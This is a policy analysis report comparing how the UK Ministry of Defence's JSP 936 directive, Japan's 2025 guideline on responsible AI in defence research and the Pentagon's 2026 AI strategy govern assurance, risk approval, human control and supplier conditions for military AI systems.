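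That is a reasonable fix, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. In their June 2026 review of the directive, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI (PulseAugur, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*). They concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisations able to apply it.

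### Civil standards and the military delta

Under paragraph 26, programmes should adopt civil standards where possible, after checking that they apply, and should consult military standards for the "military delta", the extra requirements of military use. For example, a civil standard for image data might cover how the munition's developers should label vehicles and check the labels. The need to include vehicles under camouflage nets would be part of the delta, because the civil standard would not cover it.

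Paragraph 36 applies the same term, "military delta", to a product rather than a standard. When the ministry buys a civil robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, the team must identify the military delta in the product's ODD. It must then test how far the AI's performance drops outside the "possibly benign" conditions the makers designed it for. The ministry singles out safety and security because an adversary may deliberately act against the machine.

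Both rules leave project teams to find much of the relevant guidance themselves. The directive's reference list includes one ISO standard, on human-centred design, but not ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 or any NIST document. Teams must review the latest government and commercial guidance and consider applying it even when it is optional. That guidance would now include the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the government published in September for people who design, buy or run AI products. A short reference list goes out of date more slowly, but two teams buying similar drones could choose different standards and both comply.

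Paragraphs 17 and 18 allow "tailoring" when a team can't meet a requirement, provided that the team assesses and manages the added risk. Older systems are the obvious candidates. Suppose the army wants to reuse an image-recognition model from 2019 and nobody kept records of its training data. The team can't reconstruct the records, but it can treat the unknown data as a risk, test the model on fresh images and restrict where soldiers use it. The two paragraphs don't exempt any requirement from tailoring, and they don't name anyone who must approve it. The only check is that the added risk goes into the project's ethical risk assessment, where it may raise the level of approval the project needs.

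### Approval by residual risk

Every project starts with an ethical risk assessment, which the team must repeat when a material change alters the risk. The team considers impact and likelihood together and gives each use of AI one of five ratings:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level bodies, such as the committees that oversee requirements and investment |
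| Moderate or minor | The armed service or other organisation that runs the project, which may delegate |

A project whose budget is too small to need senior approval can therefore still go to a minister on ethical grounds. The system also avoids DAGR's worst problem because it does not add ranks together.

The directive has a different weakness. The rating depends on residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence has teams assess as if the safeguards were "working as intended". Suppose the munition's operator has to confirm every target. The risk might be severe without that step, but moderate with an alert operator who catches the model's mistakes. With a moderate rating, the decision stays with the army. A senior official ought to ask whether a tired operator with ten seconds to spare will catch the mistakes, but the team has already assumed so before any senior official sees the project.

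There is still a good reason to base the rating on residual risk. Almost any weapon is dangerous before its safeguards are counted, so a rating based on inherent risk would send nearly every case to ministers, and they would soon stop reading the cases they were sent. It would be better to let a safeguard lower the rating only once there is evidence that it works.

The ministry gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects (weapons) and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these to its AI policy unit where the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. It is unclear whether this covers every weapon that uses AI or only those with a high risk rating.

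### Senior officers and annual statements

The Ministry of Defence requires each of its main budget-holding organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), and 17 organisations had one by October 2025 (*Laying the Groundwork*, 2025). The RAISO makes sure somebody competent assesses each AI project and that risks are escalated to the right level, but does not test systems personally. When a system moves from a research laboratory to the army, the army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. When the AI comes from abroad, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

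Every year, each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. This gives the ministry a named person who must answer for a whole organisation's AI, which the Pentagon's toolkit lacks. However, each organisation writes its own statement. Independent ethics assurance is not mandatory, and the directive recommends it only for large projects, significant risks and teams that regularly produce AI.

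### The stop rule

JSP 936 cites nothing from NIST, but one passage, on when to stop work on an AI system, closely resembles section 1.2.3 of the NIST framework.

| Element | NIST, section 1.2.3 | Ministry of Defence, paragraph 91 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | "unacceptable negative ethical risks" |
| Link to the cases | "such as where" | "i.e. where" |
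| The cases | Significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present | The same three |
| What stops | "development and deployment" | "deployment or development" |
| Force | "should cease" | "must be halted" |
| For how long | Until someone can sufficiently manage the risks | The same |
| Added example | None | A system in use that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until reviewed |

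The change from "should" to "must" matters most, because it turns advice that any company may ignore into an order to ministry staff.

Replacing "such as" with "i.e.", by contrast, narrows the rule. The NIST text gives the three cases as examples, so a user may find some other risk unacceptable, but the British text, read literally, makes them the whole definition. If a targeting tool kept such poor records that nobody could reconstruct its errors, a user of the NIST framework could call that unacceptable and stop, even with no sign of harm. That problem is hard to fit under any of the three cases. The added example widens the rule again, but only for systems already in use.

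The word "ethical" narrows the rule less than it appears to, because the ministry counts reliability and security among its ethical principles. The rule therefore covers a munition that turns back towards its operator. Changing NIST's "and" to "or" is probably an improvement. NIST's wording would stop both development and deployment, which makes it difficult to fix the fault. Under the British wording, the army could withdraw the munition while engineers continue to repair the model.

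The ministry did not say who decides that a risk is unacceptable, or link the stop rule to its five ratings. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary can approve a critical risk, and the directive sets no threshold at which a critical risk becomes unacceptable. The stop rule is mandatory, but it therefore applies only after someone has judged a risk unacceptable. The rule is also harder to apply to weapons, which are meant to cause severe harm. Paragraph 55 addresses this by separating harmful effects from intended military ones.

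The source of the wording is unclear. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a plan to look at "international and industry best practice" when writing guidance on ethical risk. The plan is consistent with borrowing from NIST, but the ministry had already issued the directive internally by then, so it refers to later documents.

### What suppliers have to show

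The ministry wants as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. Paragraphs 198 to 204 put most of the duties on its own contracting teams, so a supplier has to comply only if the contract repeats them. For the munition, the team would have to:

- require the software firm to demonstrate that it has the people, processes and experience for safety-related work, along with evidence for the safety argument;
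- require "compelling arguments" that open-source or other third-party components do not undermine confidence in the model;
- make sure that someone checks and documents the origin of all training and test data, including data from the ministry itself.

If the firm's evidence falls short, the ministry may have to do extra assurance work itself. Contracts only "should consider" access to the data, algorithms and model over the weapon's life. That is weak wording for a right the ministry will badly need if the firm goes bankrupt or loses interest in defence.

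The standard contracts make this harder. In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Di Cooke points out that the ministry's usual intellectual property conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written for training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns). Cooke recommends adding clauses on both and having a neutral third party hold copies in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

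A supplier may also want to control how the customer uses its product. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* describes a fictional product, Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data under terms that forbid its use to select or guide lethal force. In the scenario, analysts begin to rely on it, a contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, while the supplier argues that the tool came too close to a lethal decision. The directive tells teams to check whether foreign export controls would limit the ministry's freedom to modify and operate AI. Its supplier section doesn't mention a supplier's own terms of use, which could limit that freedom just as much.

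### A delivery robot for resupply

A hypothetical case shows what the military delta involves. The army wants to carry supplies over the last few kilometres to soldiers near the front. According to techUK, a trade association, the ministry's AI playbook lists this job for autonomous vehicles. The army buys a six-wheeled robot that already delivers groceries in several British towns. The manufacturer has two years of records, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a good safety history.

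| | What the civil evidence covers | What the delta adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Pavements, kerbs and mapped streets | Mud, rubble and maps that shelling has made useless |
| People | Upright pedestrians in ordinary clothes | Camouflaged soldiers lying down, and enemies who want to stop the robot or follow it |
| Signals | Satellite positioning and a mobile network | Jamming and false position signals |
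| Load | Groceries | Ammunition, fuel and medical supplies |
| Data | Customers' privacy | Routes and camera footage that reveal where troops are |

Much of the civil evidence remains useful. The battery, brakes and motors are the same, and the firm has records of faults and software changes that the army would need years to build up. The army also needs the civil results to measure the delta, because it can't calculate a drop in performance without knowing the starting level. Testers can do very little with a headline safety score alone.

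Some civil figures have different implications in military use, though. Suppose the robot has needed help from a remote operator once every 40 kilometres on average. In town that is a minor inconvenience. On a 4-kilometre supply run, it means a roughly 10% chance of needing help at least once. If the enemy is jamming the link, no operator can answer, so about one run in ten ends with a stranded robot. This estimate uses only the civil figures and doesn't account for mud.

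Stopping is another example. A grocery robot halts when it cannot reliably identify what is around it, which is nearly always the safe choice on a pavement. At the front, a halted robot may block the only track or leave a platoon without ammunition, and an enemy can make it halt by standing in its way. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires careful thought about whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning carry on in a reduced form. The army might have the robot back away from an obstacle and try another route. But a robot that stops less readily is more likely to run over a wounded soldier whom its cameras have not recognised as a person.

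Civil research may help with that. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military uses of civilian research, describes KI Wissen, a project on explainable pedestrian recognition for self-driving cars. It treats the project's work on explanations as "structurally the same problem" as justifying a military threat classification to a human operator. That may be true of the form an explanation takes, but the error rates may not carry over, because military targets may hide or disguise themselves to avoid detection and pedestrians don't.

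Once the team has measured the drops in performance, it can narrow the conditions of use instead of rebuilding the robot. It might allow only daylight runs on tracks that soldiers have checked that week, with no fuel on board and the manufacturer's cloud connection removed. The directive recognises limits of place, time and function as ways to contain risk. Soldiers under pressure may well ignore these limits, so operators have to know them and somebody has to monitor whether the robot is still within them.

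The delta works well for the robot because it has a civilian equivalent with a performance record. The munition has no such equivalent, so the delta makes up almost all of the evidence. Civil standards can still improve how the munition's developers collect images and control software versions.

### Unfinished guidance

The ministry's cover note described JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Part 2, the guidance, was due during 2024 and exists in some form, but the ministry doesn't seem to have published it. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a British military ethics site, offers a public training tool to help project teams discuss the ministry's AI principles, but the tool does not replace the ethical risk assessment. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same site, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2 and a library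 of past cases, and advises developers to ask their ministry partner for access to the library. A firm without a ministry partner cannot read the guidance on rating its product, though it can read the rule under which the product is sent to a minister.

Newer public documents fill part of the gap. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical body for AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* with templates, checklists and a guide to who should produce which evidence. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and limits, while a "system card" covers the risks of the system around it. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. Suppliers don't have to appoint a RAISO. Since March 2026 they have been able to test their models on defence tasks in the centre's AI Model Arena.

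These tools have to fit a faster buying process. CSIS reports that software and AI have had a three-month route to contract since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years. Three months is enough time to fill in a model card, but a purchase made in summer would leave no time to test the delivery robot in winter mud, so the contract would have to require that test after the award.

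The ministry promised to review Part 1 at least every two years, so the first review is due by November 2026, but the November 2024 version still seems to be current. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record plans to refresh the 2022 approach behind the directive and to strengthen responsible AI policy, but give no date. Panel members wanted more attention to AI agents, cybersecurity and the ethical risks of *not* using AI. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary wrote to staff about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). A revised directive could therefore set stricter rules for AI agents while loosening requirements that slow adoption.

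NATO may add another standard. In November 2024 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the Ministry of Defence said the outcome would inform Part 2 and later versions of Part 1. It is unclear whether the board has finished. A shared certificate would spare the munition's software firm from proving the same things to a dozen allied ministries. It would be less useful for the delta, because a model that one ally has tested in Baltic forests may perform badly when another ally uses it in a desert.

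Cooke proposes a national version that follows the British arrangement more closely. The government is already building a civil scheme to certify those who check AI systems, and its certificates could serve as a first qualification for defence work, with military requirements added. Cyber Essentials, a civil security certificate that the ministry requires for many of its contracts, is a precedent. The Defence AI Centre would have to publish how much evidence is enough at each of the five risk ratings, then write the military requirements.

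## Legal review before risk management: Japan's guideline

The American risk guide and the British directive both mainly address how much risk a project carries and who may accept it. By contrast, under the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, published in June 2025, officials decide whether the ministry may develop an AI-equipped weapon before anyone manages its risks. If the answer is no, the ministry cancels the project.

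### Why the law might come first

Risk management allows trade-offs that a legal prohibition rules out. Suppose a firm proposes a munition that dives at any moving vehicle within ten kilometres. A risk team would record that it may hit civilian cars, suggest limits on its use, and weigh the remaining danger against its military value. A lawyer would ask whether its users can direct it at a military target at all. If they can't, IHL forbids the weapon regardless of its accident rate. In DAGR, the same objection would be one entry under the "operational" factor, next to reputation.

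The legality of a weapon also depends on choices that engineers make early. If a person is to approve each target, the weapon needs a data link, a display and enough time between detection and attack. Adding these to a finished design could mean starting the design again. The ministry also loses the least if it cancels before a project begins, when it has little more than a concept paper. After three years of work, the project office, the contractor and the armed service that wants the weapon all have a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable.

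The ministry also wants the guideline to make its decisions more predictable for companies that take part in research, and so to promote AI in defence equipment. Companies would benefit from learning that a weapon is unacceptable before they hire engineers to build it.

Reviewers have hardly anything to review at the concept stage. Until a prototype exists, nobody knows whether an image-recognition model can tell a soldier from a farmer. Few officers will describe their own concept as indiscriminate, so an early review may catch only badly written proposals.

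The ministry deals with this by continuing to check legal compliance after the first review. Its technical requirements are meant to test whether a prototype can still meet the legal requirements once troops use it, and officials are supposed to confirm both sets at later milestones. Approval at the first review is therefore conditional, which seems right. But the guideline orders cancellation only for projects that fail that first review. It has no rule for a prototype that fails a later technical review, when cancelling would cost far more.

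### How officials sort the projects

The guideline covers work from the concept stage to the end of research and development, mainly on projects that build prototypes. The ministry uses "AI" to mean machine learning. Staff first ask whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive power in the system containing the AI. If it doesn't, the system is low-risk, and the project office does its own assessment against the technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings, without either formal review.

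If the output does affect a destructive function, the project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts. The reviewers, who include legal experts and the ministry offices in charge, apply Requirement A. It has two parts:

- A-1 concerns the law. Reviewers check the concept against the IHL rules on unnecessary suffering, distinction, proportionality and precaution. Troops must also be able to use the weapon under Japanese law.
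- A-2 bars lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". The concept must allow for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and a responsible chain of command.

The ministry acknowledges that A-1 is not specific to AI, since it already refuses to develop weapons that it could not lawfully use. The wording is also weaker in Japanese than in the ministry's English translation. The translation bars projects that are "non-compliant" with the law, while the Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, bars systems whose compliance *cannot be ensured*. Read literally, the Japanese only requires reviewers to establish that lawful use is possible. But the detailed questions under A-1 go further, requiring the concept to include actual measures for distinction and proportionality.

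A-2 is a policy that the ministry may revise if Japan comes to a new view in international talks. It follows a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons that Japan submitted in May 2024 for a United Nations report. No international definition of such weapons exists, and the guideline does not define "appropriate" or "completely".

A project that passes the legal review is classified as high-risk. A panel of ministry staff with expertise in AI then reviews it against the seven parts of Requirement B at milestones such as project start, design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation.

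### Seven technical requirements

In its 2024 AI strategy, the ministry said it would refer to the ideas on human-centredness, safety and fairness in Japan's civilian AI Guidelines for Business, while also following the international debate (summarised in 防衛省, 2024). The 2025 guideline doesn't cite the civilian guidelines, but most of Requirement B has a counterpart among their ten principles.

| Requirement | Closest business principle | Kept, changed or new |
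|---|---|---|
| B-1 Human responsibility | Human-centredness; accountability | Changed: the human in question is the operator, whose role and responsibility the design must make clear |
| B-2 Operator's understanding | Education and literacy; transparency | Changed: training people and informing customers become demands on the design, which must also discourage over-reliance |
| B-3 Fairness | Fairness | Kept: developers look for the causes of "undue and harmful bias" and reduce it |
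| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | Transparency; accountability | Kept: developers document data, methods and algorithms so that others can check them later |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Safety; security | Changed: tests should use data that imitate operations, and the AI must not make connected equipment less reliable |
| B-6 Safety | Safety | Kept, but only for malfunctions, serious failures and accidents |
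| B-7 Compliance with law | None of the ten | New: troops must be able to operate the system in line with IHL as well as domestic law |

Three of the other business principles (privacy, fair competition and innovation) have no requirement of their own. The ministry opens the guideline with a list of AI's risks that includes privacy, copyright, false information and employment. Of the seven requirements, only B-7 could address most of these risks, and only to the extent that the law does.

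Requirement B is closer to a military source, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched this non-binding statement in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. All seven parts of Requirement B have a counterpart in the declaration. For example, B-1 repeats the call for "appropriate" care, and B-4 also covers data sources and design procedures. The main difference is in B-3. Under the declaration, states should minimise *unintended* bias, the Pentagon's term, whereas the Japanese text refers to *harmful* bias, NIST's term. B-6 also omits the declaration's example of a safeguard, the ability to disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

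The tools come from the United States as well. In an appendix, the ministry picks 14 from the Pentagon's RAI Toolkit and matches them to its own requirements. This saved a lot of work, since the Pentagon had already sorted the tools. They include:

- for B-2, a nine-question survey that measures how far people trust a system;
- for B-3, FairML, which looks for links between a model's predictions and attributes such as sex and race, and so has little obvious use for a model that recognises vehicles;
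- for B-4, templates for describing a dataset or a model;
- for B-5, a library that attacks a model in order to measure how well it resists;
- for B-6, software that detects unusual data.

The appendix offers no tool for B-1 or B-7, the requirements on human responsibility and law. These two tie Requirement B most closely to Requirement A. Civilian software can measure a model's uncertainty, but it can't determine whether an operator has enough control over an attack. The survey for B-2 has a similar gap because it measures how much a crew trusts a system, and even complete trust can be mistaken.

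For accuracy and related qualities, the ministry points to nine measures that CDAO uses, including robustness against attack, speed, and "drift", the change over time in the data a model receives. The explanatory notes in the Japanese original also quote a B-5 criterion on whether developers have considered the effects of retraining a model in service. The loitering munition would need this check because it is retrained frequently. The criterion seems to have been lost in drafting, since it is missing from the list that reviewers apply and from the English translation of the notes.

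### Two unmanned ground vehicles

The Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a short summary of the guideline, includes a picture of a planned system of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) that would gather information, keep watch, carry supplies and patients, and destroy enemy UGVs. Two such vehicles could share a chassis and much of their software but still go through different checks.

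A UGV that only carries supplies is low-risk, because its AI follows a route and avoids obstacles, and no output reaches a weapon. The project office itself would work through Requirement B. It would decide who takes over when the vehicle gets stuck (B-1), test the cameras for the same front-line conditions as the British delivery robot (B-5), and provide a safety mechanism, such as an emergency stop (B-6). It might also have to check the traffic rules for driving on public roads (B-7).

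This is a sensible amount of work for a slow vehicle on a training ground. But "low-risk" here means only that the AI doesn't affect a destructive function. The ministry drew the line with lethal autonomous weapons in mind. A supply vehicle can still run somebody over, and a UGV that carries wounded people would also count as low-risk, even though a wrong turn could kill a patient. The British system handles this better because it rates machines by the likelihood and impact of harm, whether or not they are armed.

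The second UGV carries a gun, and its AI selects enemy UGVs as targets. The AI's output affects a destructive function, so the project needs a legal and policy review before it starts. Unnecessary suffering is a minor issue when the target is a machine. Distinction is harder, because the concept has to include a way to tell an armed UGV from one that carries patients or belongs to a farmer, and a way to hold fire when people are nearby.

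The result under A-2 depends on the role of the operator:

- If the operator sees each target and decides whether to fire, the concept should pass, provided that the operator has time to make a real decision.
- If the UGV chooses and attacks targets wherever it happens to be, with nobody supervising it or able to intervene, it should fail, and the project ends there.
- If the operator sets an area, a time limit and a type of target, and the UGV then attacks by itself while the operator watches, the answer is unclear. A human has made a judgement, but about a class of targets instead of a particular one.

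Armed forces are most likely to want the third design, because an enemy can jam the link that the first design depends on. Reviewers could reasonably decide either way on the third design. A gun aimed only at machines would still kill a person if the model made a mistake, so a developer who argued that it isn't "lethal" and so falls outside A-2 would have a weak argument.

If the concept passes, the technical reviews begin. Before design approval, the panel might check that the operator's screen shows what the AI saw and how certain it was. Before testing, it might ask whether the test data include damaged vehicles, smoke and attempts to fool the camera. Before operation, it would look at the test results. The ministry also recommends lending prototypes to units of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, and improving them after each trial. The units become responsible for managing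 the risks only once testing has reduced those risks to a level they can manage.

The difference between the two vehicles is less clear if they work together. Suppose the supply UGV's cameras detect an enemy vehicle and it sends the position to the armed UGV. Its output then affects the other vehicle's gun. The guideline's test refers to destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", so whether the test covers the supply UGV depends on whether the system is one vehicle or the whole group. A project office that wants to avoid two formal reviews has a reason to define the system as one vehicle.

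### Officials who review their own ministry

The Japan Times described objectivity and reliability as "a key challenge" for the guideline, because ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. To address this, the ministry has the office that runs a project present it to a separate panel, which makes the decision. The panel can also hear from outside experts in technical reviews.

Separating the reviewers from the project managers has some value, since a lawyer with no stake in the armed UGV will probably ask harder questions than its project manager. But the panel consults outside experts only "as necessary", so the people whose independence is in doubt decide when to consult them. In the diagrams in the ministry's summary, the reviewers and project managers all belong to the government. The diagrams show outside experts giving opinions in the technical review, but none taking part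 in the legal review, which can end a project. The guideline doesn't require the ministry to publish either review.

Loose criteria make this worse. Several questions under Requirement B are only about whether a team has *considered* something, such as security controls or measures to prevent breaches of the law. Bias must stay within "an acceptable level", but the guideline gives no figure. A strict panel could demand thorough answers, but a panel under pressure to approve a popular project could accept almost any answer. Giving an outside member a vote, or publishing a summary of each decision, would make it harder for the panel to be lenient.

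The ministry could appoint one or two cleared outsiders to each panel and still keep the advantages of an internal panel. Internal members can see classified details, know how the Self-Defense Forces would use the weapon, and can meet at short notice.

### Data that firms keep to themselves

The other weakness The Japan Times pointed out is that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much proprietary AI data companies disclose. Reviewers can hardly judge the armed UGV's model if the supplier treats the training images as a trade secret.

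The ministry's main answer is B-4, which covers whether developers have made the system's data, methods and algorithms clear, and whether someone can verify them later. It also calls for a named person accountable for the work, and this extends to businesses in the project.

This gives reviewers something specific to ask for, but no legal right to it. The guideline contains no disclosure clause for contracts, no procedure for inspecting trade secrets in confidence and no penalty for refusal. A firm could fill in one of the recommended templates with a paragraph about "licensed and synthetic images of military vehicles", which would describe the data without letting anyone check it.

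The milestones do give the ministry some leverage, since it can withhold design approval until the firm cooperates. That leverage is strongest early on and when a second firm could do the job, but weak against the only supplier of a model that a half-built weapon already depends on. As in the American and British cases, the ministry should secure access to the data in the first contract.

### The guideline since June 2025

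The ministry called the guideline a "living document" and said it would set out the detailed review procedures separately. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published those procedures, a second version or the result of any review. Some of these may exist internally, but the public cannot tell whether the legal review has ever stopped or changed a project.

The guideline also came too late for some of the work it was meant to govern. Of the four projects in the ministry's summary, three had begun before June 2025, and one of these, a long-endurance underwater vehicle, was due to finish in fiscal 2024. The ministry decides case by case how far the guideline applies to projects already under way.

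On 27 November 2026, the ministry followed the guideline with a broader policy, the Defense AI Vision, which sets five principles for all its uses of AI. The first leaves judgement and responsibility with humans. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reports that the ministry insists "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, shows that the Vision fills some of the guideline's gaps by calling for monitoring in service, regular reassessment, checks after each update and the ability to return to an earlier version. These measures would cover the retrained munition, at least in principle.

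Under the Vision, the ministry also wants to be able to update, stop or replace AI products by its own decision, and to check whether it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. 小島 (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感*, considers this difficult, given how far the industry depends on American companies. Even if the ministry succeeds, the right to move its own data does not include the right to see a supplier's training data.

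On human control, the Vision may point towards a looser reading of A-2. It restates that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the ministry wants to move beyond having people merely confirm an AI's outputs. People would instead set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk, and intervene when necessary. This resembles the third design for the armed UGV, in which the operator sets limits and then watches. The ministry has left the question of where supervision takes place in each mission to later plans.

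Speed is one reason the defense ministry might prefer that design. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry concluded from the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side that the Self-Defense Forces must keep pace with American decision-making. International talks are unlikely to settle the matter soon, as 日本時事新聞 reports that states failed to agree to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons and will go on drafting until 2028.

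The civilian guidelines are changing faster. The communications and economy ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama's *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The next version is due in March 2027. The draft plan covers AI agents and robots, and sets out how developers, providers and users can limit a system's authority and stop it when something goes wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). Those measures would suit the supply UGV well and would add the off switch missing from B-6.

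A larger gap is that the guideline applies to research and development, while the ministry increasingly wants to buy finished products. Its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要*, includes the development of a small general-purpose UGV, which should fall under the guideline. The request also covers the purchase of attack drones and a system to help headquarters select targets. The ministry wants to build that system quickly from existing foreign technology. The ban on weapons that Japan cannot lawfully use also applies to purchases. But if the ministry buys an attack drone with its AI already trained, the guideline does not require a panel to review it against A-2 or the seven technical requirements.

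## Fewer conditions and faster adoption: US policy since 2026

DAGR, JSP 936 and Japan's guideline all add questions, reviews or approvals before an AI model reaches troops. Since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have tried to remove as many of these steps as they can, and to stop suppliers from adding their own conditions. They argue that conditions take time a military cannot spare, and that the law and the chain of command already limit what it may do.

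### What a delay costs

A bank loses some business if it holds back a new credit model for three months, but an army at war has to keep fighting with the old model, which may be worse. Suppose the loitering munition attacks the wrong vehicle 3% of the time, a new version does so 1% of the time, and troops launch 1,000 munitions a month. A three-month review would lead to 60 extra attacks on the wrong vehicle (2% of 3,000), and some of those vehicles would have civilians in them. An assessment that lists only the ways the new version could fail would leave out this harm from delay.

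Waiting does even more harm when the enemy adapts. If it repaints its vehicles every few weeks, the images in a three-month-old test report may no longer match the vehicles on the battlefield. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has long used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). "Speed defines victory in the AI era", he says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

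But the calculation depends on the 3% and 1% figures, which only testing can supply. If the new version were actually wrong 5% of the time, skipping the review would cause the same 60 extra mistakes in three months. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to run shorter tests aimed at whatever has changed, but it doesn't justify fielding an untested model.

### Limits from law and command

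Soldiers must obey IHL whether or not anyone has completed a risk assessment. Military lawyers advise commanders, commanders answer for the attacks they order, and an elected president heads the American chain of command. A software company has no comparable standing, because it usually knows little about the operation, voters can't remove its managers, and it may later change its terms of use. An analyst who works with three companies' models might also have to remember three sets of forbidden uses.

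The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage.

This is a strong argument against letting a company decide which targets are legitimate, but a weaker argument that the existing limits are sufficient. International humanitarian law clearly forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's main restrictions on them are in Directive 3000.09, which its own leaders can change. The Pentagon's lawyers are also the first to decide whether a use is lawful, often based on facts that outsiders cannot see,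 so a supplier that gives up its own limits has to trust their judgement.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, turned these arguments into policy in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wants an "AI-first" force, starting with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

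Most of Hegseth's orders come with a deadline:

| Time allowed | Order |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Any office that refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Each armed service, combatant command and defence agency picks at least three more projects to speed up |
| 90 days | CDAO sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days (8 July 2026) | Officials put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services |
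| Six months | Users demonstrate an early version of each of the seven projects |
| 30 days from public release | Suppliers' newest models are ready for troops to use |

The last of these is probably the hardest to combine with a civilian framework. Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a supplier whose product needs three months of assurance work after each release is at a disadvantage.

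He also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification and cybersecurity authorisations. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Read literally, that power covers most of the American rules in this report: the RAI Toolkit, DAGR, Directive 3000.09, and even the policy that requires legal reviews of weapons. The board can't waive IHL itself or the statute that requires operational testing before full production. It is unclear which requirements the board has waived so far.

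The under secretary for research and engineering set up the board's chain of authority and also oversees CDAO, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, as GAO notes. CDAO, which writes the Pentagon's responsible AI guidance, now works under the official whose board can waive that guidance.

The Department of War tells CDAO to judge success by how quickly projects deploy AI, how much staff use it, and its "mission impact". Decisions about which systems to fund or drop will rest mainly on usage and mission impact. Measuring mission impact makes sense, because a model with excellent laboratory scores may not help a tired crew, but the strategy doesn't define the term. If the munition cut the time from detection to attack from ten minutes to two, it could score very well on mission impact even if it hit more tractors, unless CDAO chose to include those errors in the measure.

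### A new meaning for responsible AI

Hegseth redefines "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He says the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 describe AI systems and the people who run them, while the new requirement on usage limits concerns the terms of a contract. A model would pass the requirement if it had no forbidden uses and fail if it had even one, however much or little it had been tested.

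Hegseth did not repeal the older principles, but he ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. In October 2026 GAO still described responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of carrying out those principles, so both meanings of the term are in use. Where they conflict, the strategy's meaning probably prevails because the strategy is newer and has deadlines. Hegseth states that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

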